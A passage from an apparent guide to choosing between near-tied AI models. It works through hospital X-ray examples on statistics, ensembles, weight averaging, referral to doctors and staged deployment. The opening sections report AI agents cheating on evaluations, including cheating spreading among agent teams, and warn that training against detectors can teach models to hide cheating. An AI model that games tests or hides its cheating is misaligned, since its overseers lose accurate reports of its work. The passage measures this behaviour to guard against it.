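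The 3.3-point gap is uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also averaged 4.1%. If Fable's uncertainty is similar, its standard error is about 1.7 points. Even if Astra's rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the gap would then run from about 0 to 6.6 points. A paired comparison by scenario might narrow that interval. The result favours Astra, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

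Extra runs of the same scenarios would help only a little, because a model may cheat often in a few scenarios and never in the others. For example, a model's cheating rate might average 4% while its true rates vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 125 | 2.3 points |
| 25 scenarios, 50 runs each | 1,250 | 1.7 |
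| 250 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1,250 | 0.7 |

Twenty-five scenarios can therefore expose a model that cheats habitually, but they can't confidently rank two models that rarely cheat. They are also poor at ruling out rare cheating. A model with a true cheating rate of 2.4% would still have about a 5% chance of never cheating in 125 independent runs.

Testing for one kind of bad behaviour also cannot replace testing for another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

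Results for a single agent may not carry over to a team of agents either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A company should test either model in teams if it plans to use it that way.

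Cheating can also make models with different capabilities appear tied. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Suppose two agents each pass 70% of their tasks, but one cheats in 4.1% of runs and the other in 0.8%. If every run with cheating was scored as a pass, their honest pass rates would be 65.9% and 69.2%. The team should mark passes obtained by cheating as failures before it decides which models are tied.

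### Building a behavioural tie-breaker

Suppose the hospital wants an agent to clear a backlog of reports. The worrying shortcut is to mark reports as checked without reading them. The hospital could build its test as follows:

1. Write down which actions count as cheating and how serious each one is.
2. Collect many different scenarios from the hospital's own work, in preference to many runs of a few. Include some in which the agent can't finish honestly and should say so.
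3. Plant shortcuts that leave a trace, such as a report whose text contradicts its summary.
4. Record honest completions as well as cheating, because an agent that does nothing never cheats.
5. Compare the tied models scenario by scenario, and keep a second set of scenarios for the winner.

Planted shortcuts make cheating detection more reliable. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, adds them to an existing set of computing tasks because human reviewers and AI judges can both miss cheating. But this method catches only cheating that uses the planted shortcuts. The US standards agency NIST searched transcripts of agents' work for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. It cautions that its figures may leave out cases it didn't detect. The hospital should also have someone read a random sample of the runs with no detected cheating to estimate how many cases its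 detector misses.

Choosing the model with the fewest detected cases introduces selection bias into its reported rate. The second set of scenarios can remove that bias, but the chosen model may still cheat in ways the detector misses. Suppose that 10 of 20 tied models are honest, five cheat detectably and five cheat undetectably. Rejecting the five detected cheats raises the share of honest models from half to two thirds, but it also raises the share of undetected cheats from a quarter to a third. New scenarios with the same detector would miss the same cheats, so the second set needs different shortcuts and a different method of detection.

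The danger grows if developers train on the test. Choosing among 20 finished models can't create a form of cheating that none of them had, but training against a detector can reward a model for hiding what it does. Developers can also train against a detector unintentionally, by changing the training recipe after each result and keeping whatever lowers the rate of detected cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The hospital should keep its own scenarios private too, and write new ones if a supplier has seen the old ones.

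## Making the decision: one model, several, or a person

Each test described so far can rule out some candidates, and a team usually needs several of them to reach a choice. Suppose the X-ray team trains six new models, labelled A to F afresh, for use at its own hospital and later at a second one. Before seeing any scores, it writes down four steps:

1. Keep every model that passes a non-inferiority test against the top scorer on 4,000 validation images, with a tolerance of 1.5 points.
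2. Drop any model that does significantly worse than the best remaining one on children, the smallest group the team has named. Children account for 400 of the 4,000 images.
3. Drop any model that does significantly worse than the best remaining one on 600 labelled images from the second hospital.
4. If more than one model is left, choose the one with the highest accuracy on children.

| Model | All 4,000 images | Children | Second hospital | Outcome |
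|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.3% | 82.0% | | Out at step 2 |
| B | 91.1% | 86.5% | 84.0% | Out at step 3 |
| C | 91.0% | 83.0% | 87.5% | Loses the tie-break |
| D | 90.8% | 87.0% | 87.8% | Wins |
| E | 90.6% | 85.0% | 83.5% | Out at step 3 |
| F | 89.2% | | | Out at step 1 |
| Standard error of a paired difference | 0.45 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 points | |

In step 1, a model passes if its gap to A plus 0.74 points (1.645 × 0.45) is less than 1.5 points. E passes narrowly at 1.44, and F fails at 2.84.

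D has the best score on children, so step 2 compares the other four models with D. Correcting for four comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.5 standard errors, or 4.7 points. A is 5 points behind and drops out. C is 4 points behind and stays in only because 400 images are too few to show that it is worse. Step 3 makes three comparisons, so the threshold is 2.4 standard errors, or 3.4 points. B and E are 3.8 and 4.3 points behind D, and both drop out. The tie-break then picks D over C.

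The team opens its locked test set, 2,000 other images from the second hospital, and D scores 86.9% ± 1.5 points. That is 0.9 points below its score in step 3, which is not surprising because a score on 600 images has a standard error of 1.3 points. The team should also have set a minimum standard beforehand for using any model. D passes if the team required the whole interval to be above 85%, but if it required 86%, D fails and doctors go on reading the images themselves.

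Choosing D over A means 20 fewer mistakes on the 400 images of children, but 40 more on the other 3,600.

### How the rule affects the winner

Four of the six models could have won under a reasonable rule.

| Change to the rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| None | D |
| Tolerance of 1 point | B |
| Correction for five comparisons in step 1 | C |
| Tie-break by overall accuracy | C |
| Second hospital before children, if A would score 91.5% there | A |

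With a tolerance of 1 point, only A and B pass step 1, and B beats A on children by 4.5 points, or 2.4 standard errors. The hospital would then use B, which is 3.8 points less accurate than D at the second hospital. The correction in step 1 raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.33, so D narrowly fails at 1.55 points. C passes and later beats B at the second hospital. In the last row, A would lead D by 3.7 points at the second hospital, which exceeds the 3.5-point threshold for four comparisons, so every other model would drop out before the team looked at children.

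After choosing a model, the team can try such alternative rules to see how much the choice depends on the rule. Switching between C and D would hardly matter at the second hospital, but it could matter a great deal for children. The team shouldn't use the results to pick a different model, since that would be another search over rules.

Fixed thresholds also discard information. B would have stayed in if it had been half a point closer to D. A weighted average avoids this. If the team expects half its images from each hospital, the expected accuracies are 89.3% for D, 89.25% for C, 87.6% for B and 87.1% for E. C and D are almost level, so the team would still need a tie-break.

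### Averaging the models' answers

The team could also use C and D together in an ensemble, which runs several models on each case and combines their answers, usually by averaging their probabilities or taking a majority vote.

Averaging models' probabilities can't give a higher loss than the models' average loss, because the loss, −ln p, is convex (its curve bends upward). If C gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and D gives it 0.3, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged probability, 0.6, has a loss of 0.51. Accuracy has no such guarantee, because when two of three models are wrong about an image, a majority vote is certain to be wrong, while a model picked at random would be right a third of the time.

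An ensemble improves most when its members make different mistakes. In the medical imaging experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues, one set of blood cell models averaged 99.1% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, 50 of them would have failed to agree on about 36% of images, but they failed to agree on only 3.1%. Such overlap limits the benefit of adding models. If each model's random error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k models is

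σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With ρ = 0.6, five models reduce the variance to 68% of σ², and 50 models reduce it only to 61%.

Ensembles can beat a single model with about as many weights. Kim and colleagues tested small language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. One 300-million-parameter model averaged 58.5%, and an ensemble of five such models averaged 63.0%. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, nearly as many as the five combined, averaged 60.7%.

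Running five models takes five times as much computation as running one, so Kim and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains one new model to imitate others. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text generated by the members of an ensemble, and it averaged 62.2%. About half of its gain over an ordinary model may have come from the extra training on generated text, because a model trained partly on text from just one other model reached 60.5%.

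### Averaging the models' weights

Another way to get a single model is to average the weights themselves. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, did this with models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup takes three steps:

1. Sort the models by validation accuracy and start with the best.
2. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
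3. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

The main experiment fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. The greedy soup kept five of the models. The table's last column shows average accuracy on five shifted image sets, including sketches and ObjectNet.

| | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
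| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

The two best single models were half a point apart on ordinary photographs, but a team that picked the wrong one would have lost 4 points on shifted ones. Every form of averaging beat both models on the shifted images, and the greedy soup required running only one model per image.

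The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a larger experiment with 58 models, the greedy soup beat the model with the best validation score by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.6 points on shifted images. In eight text classification comparisons, the improvement ranged from 0 to 1.4 points. Unlike ensembles, soups didn't improve calibration.

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for when a soup does better than an ensemble. For an equal average of two models,

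soup's loss − ensemble's loss ≈ (V − K)/8.

K is the curvature of the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. It is positive if the line crosses a valley, which favours the soup. V measures how much the difference between the two models' outputs varies across the answers to which the soup gives high probability. It always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation tracked the real differences well, except for models trained with the largest step size.

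### When averaging weights fails

Averaging the weights of two models can produce a useless one, even if the originals behave identically. For example, suppose a network with two internal units takes an input x and outputs v₁ × max(0, u₁x) + v₂ × max(0, u₂x). With u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output is always x. Swapping the two units gives u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), which produces the same output. Averaging the two networks' weights sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

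Separately trained networks can order their units differently in this way, but models fine-tuned from the same weights often stay compatible. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two or four language models they had trained from scratch, the averaged models scored about 35% on the three question sets, where guessing gives 33%. When they instead continued training copies of one existing model, the average of eight copies scored 41.3% on mathematics tests, slightly above the 40.6% for an ensemble of the same eight.

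Reordering the units to match before averaging doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) found that the average of separately trained image models was still less accurate than the originals after reordering. Averaging can also fail when the models share a starting point. Wortsman and colleagues saw failures after training with large step sizes, and *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging fine-tuned models that differed in one training setting.

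For two seeds of one fine-tuning recipe, the risk may be small. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested models along the straight line between two such seeds and found that accuracy dipped by about 0.7 points (interval 0.1 to 1.5). Another pair showed no clear dip. The first two seeds disagreed with each other on 8.3% of decisions, while their midpoint disagreed with each of them on between 4% and 5%, so it behaved like a compromise between them.

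*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) points out that large soups are impractical for very large models, because soups work best with many varied fine-tuned versions. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) proposes a method that needs only two fine-tuned versions and their starting weights. It tries many mixtures and picks one by its accuracy on a small labelled sample from the target.

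A team can also average weights within a single training run, so it doesn't have to pick one checkpoint. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged the weights from every training step, starting when validation loss stopped improving and ending when it had clearly begun to rise. On five image benchmarks with a hidden target domain, average target accuracy rose from 63.3% with ordinary training to 66.9%, while the best earlier methods averaged 65.3%. A team has to plan for this before training, since it needs the weights from every step in that period.

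Any averaged model is a new candidate. C scores 83% on children and D scores 87%, but those figures don't show what a soup of the two would score. The team has to put the soup through the same steps as the other models, using images that weren't used to choose its ingredients.

### Referring disagreements to a person

Instead of averaging C and D, the hospital could accept their answer when they agree and send the image to a doctor when they don't. The table shows how this would work on the 600 images from the second hospital.

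| | C right | C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D right | 491 | 36 |
| D wrong | 34 | 39 |

The models disagree on 70 images, so doctors would read 11.7% of the total. The models agree on the other 530 and are right on 491 of them, or 92.6%. If doctors are right on about 95% of the referred images, overall accuracy is 92.9%, compared with 87.8% for D alone. The referred images are probably harder than most, but if doctors were right on 80% of them, overall accuracy would still be 91.2%. D is right on 36 of the 70, so referral is more accurate than using D alone as long as doctors are right on more than about 51%.

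Lockfisch and colleagues tested this kind of abstention with two and five models, accepting an answer only if all the models agreed. They drew two groups of models at random and compared them to see whether the accepted answers still depended on the choice of seeds. The table shows their results for an easy task and a hard one.

| | Blood cells, ConvNeXt | Breast ultrasound, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
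| Agreement between two single models | 99.60% | 88.53% |
| Agreement between two pairs, where both answered | 99.95% | 98.43% |
| Images referred with pairs | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Agreement between two groups of five, where both answered | 100% | 100% |
| Images referred with groups of five | 1.0% | 28.7% |

Groups of five removed the measured disagreement, but they referred a large share of the breast ultrasounds. These figures count only images on which both groups gave an answer, so one group used alone would refer fewer images. In a separate analysis of the ultrasounds, a single group of six referred 24.7% of images and was right on 92.4% of the rest.

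All six models give the same wrong answer on about 5.7% of the ultrasounds (0.753 × 7.6%). Of the 156 test images, about 39 would be referred and about nine would get a wrong answer with no warning. A typical single model would be wrong on about 25 images, so the vote catches most of its errors but misses more than a third.

Agreement can even be highest among poor models. When Lockfisch and colleagues assembled the ultrasound group by adding the least accurate models first, the first eight disagreed relatively little because they got the same images wrong. Disagreement jumped when better models were added, because they got some of those images right. A hospital that had trained only the first eight might have mistaken their agreement for evidence that they were reliable.

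In the example with C and D, the hidden errors are the 39 images that both models get wrong, which comparing the two cannot reveal. To estimate how common such errors are, the hospital should have doctors label a random sample of the images on which the models agree. With 300 such images, it would expect to find about 22 errors and could measure the rate to within about 3 percentage points. Adding a model with a different architecture or different training data is more likely to expose some of the shared errors than adding another seed of the same recipe.

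The rule for what counts as disagreement also matters. With a 50% cutoff, two models that give pneumonia probabilities of 49% and 51% disagree, while two that give 10% and 49% agree. The hospital could instead use the models' average probability to decide which images to refer, or accept an answer when 80% or 90% of a large group of models agrees. If the rule requires unanimity, referrals keep rising as models are added, and requiring all 50 ultrasound models to agree would have led to referral of 48% of images.

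A single model can also abstain by referring the images on which it is least confident. Lockfisch and colleagues compared their groups only with single models that had to answer every case, so they don't show that disagreement is a better signal than low confidence. The X-ray team can check by referring the 70 images on which D is least confident and counting the errors among the other 530. If there are 39 errors or fewer, the team doesn't need C for this purpose.

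Referral rates may also differ between groups. If the models disagree on 30% of children's images and 10% of adults', children will wait longer for results when doctors are busy. The team should report the share referred and the hidden error rate for each group.

### Watching for a rise in disagreement

Disagreement between models can also be a sign that conditions have changed, and checking for it requires no new labels. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, designed an ensemble to detect such changes in tabular data. They train models on different subsets of the input features, keep those with similar accuracy, and group them by which features most affect their predictions. From these groups they choose models that respond differently to altered data, because they expect such models to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

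If the second hospital takes 400 images a week, C and D should disagree on about 47, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The team could investigate whenever the count reaches 66, three standard deviations above the average. A low count would be only weak evidence that both models were still accurate, because a new machine might cause them to make the same errors.

### Keeping tied models in reserve

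The models that were not selected may still be useful if the chosen one later fails. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argue that an organisation can respond to a newly discovered weakness by switching to another model from the tied set, which is much faster than training a new one.

This helps only if the replacement gives different answers on the inputs the original model gets wrong. On any set of inputs, two models' error rates can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which their answers differ. If D gets 60% of a new kind of image wrong and a spare gives a different answer on only 10% of them, the spare must get at least 50% wrong.

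Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on small decision trees. They altered the inputs to fool the most accurate tree, then measured how accurately the other trees in the tied set classified the altered inputs. Trees that had differed most from the best tree in classifying the original data tended to do better. An attacker who knew about several trees could try to fool them all at once, but Hsu and colleagues found this difficult and not always possible for the trees they studied. This finding is weaker evidence about large networks.

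They also prove that tied models stay nearly tied after a small enough shift in the inputs. If two models are within 1.5 points of the best, they remain within 3 points as long as the KL divergence between the old and new inputs is at most 0.03²/8, or about 0.0001. If the only change were in the share of portable-machine images, the theorem would cover a rise from 10% to only about 10.5%. The models may stay tied after larger changes, but the team has to test that.

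The best spare depends on where D fails. C is the natural replacement if D fails at the second hospital, but a poor one if D fails on children. B is stronger on children but weaker at the second hospital. The team should keep both and, before switching, label some of the images D is failing on to check that the spare does better on them.

Keeping spare models in-house adds little privacy risk, but publishing them can expose the training data. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues used a program that reconstructs training examples from published decision trees. The reconstructions became more accurate as the researchers released more trees, especially when the trees differed greatly. Each model was trained on only 100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much a large medical network would reveal. A hospital that wants to be open about its selection can publish the losing models'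 scores without releasing the models.

### Releasing the model in stages

Even a good locked test can miss problems that arise only in daily use. A new machine might save images in a different format, or the hospital's software might rotate them before they reach the model. The team can look for such faults by running D on live images and recording its answers without showing them to anyone. Doctors continue to read every image as usual, so their diagnoses provide labels with little extra work.

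A hospital with 20,000 images a year would collect about 1,530 in four weeks. If D has no serious failures on them, the 95% upper limit on its serious failure rate is roughly 3/1,530, or 0.2%. The hospital can also use silent running to compare D with a model it already uses. If the two disagree on 11.7% of images, the hospital needs about 2,300 images, or six weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy.

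Silent running can't show how doctors respond to the model. They may trust it too much, ignore it or spend longer on each image. To find out, the hospital can next use D's answers for a small random sample of patients, with a doctor checking each answer. Some of these doctors should make their own diagnosis before they see the model's, so that their judgement is an independent check.

A small share of the images provides little evidence about rare failures. If the hospital uses D for 5% of its images, it will have about 77 cases after four weeks, and even if D fails on none of them, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 4%. The silent stage should therefore come first and cover all the images. The team can then use the live stage to study how people work with the model. For both stages, the team should decide in advance what would make it stop, such as one dangerous error with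 an obvious technical cause or a referral rate above 20%.

### Costs and records

The options differ mainly in how many models run on each image and how much work they create for people.

| Option | Models run per image | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | None |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | Testing the ensemble |
| Soup | 1 | Testing a new model |
| C and D with referral | 2 | Doctors read about 12% of images |
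| One model with two spares | 1 | Storing and retesting the spares |

For X-rays, people's time is likely to cost more than computing. If every image were like those at the second hospital and took a doctor three minutes, referring disagreements between C and D would take about 117 hours a year. If the doctors were right 95% of the time, this would prevent roughly 1,000 errors, or one for about every seven minutes of reading. At three minutes each, the 6,600 labels for the selection and locked test would take 330 hours, but the hospital needs them only once. For a large language model that answers millions of requests, running a second model every time could cost more than people's time.

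If the hospital has enough doctors, referral is the best of these options on the numbers here. If the model has to answer every image, an ensemble of C and D is worth testing, because it needs no further training and the hospital could run both models. A soup makes more sense when running two models would take too much computing and the candidates were fine-tuned from the same weights. D alone is a reasonable choice if neither kind of averaging improves on it for children and at the second hospital.

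Whichever option it chooses, the team should keep a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the decision:

- the written rule, its date and any later changes, with reasons
- every candidate, including those that lost, with its seed, settings and training data
- every score, with the number of cases and the standard error
- how often the team used each labelled set, and for what
- the locked test result and the minimum standard
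- the spares, the signs that would prompt a switch, and who can order one

The record should include the losing candidates, because a reader can't judge the selection bias in D's 87.8% without knowing how many there were.
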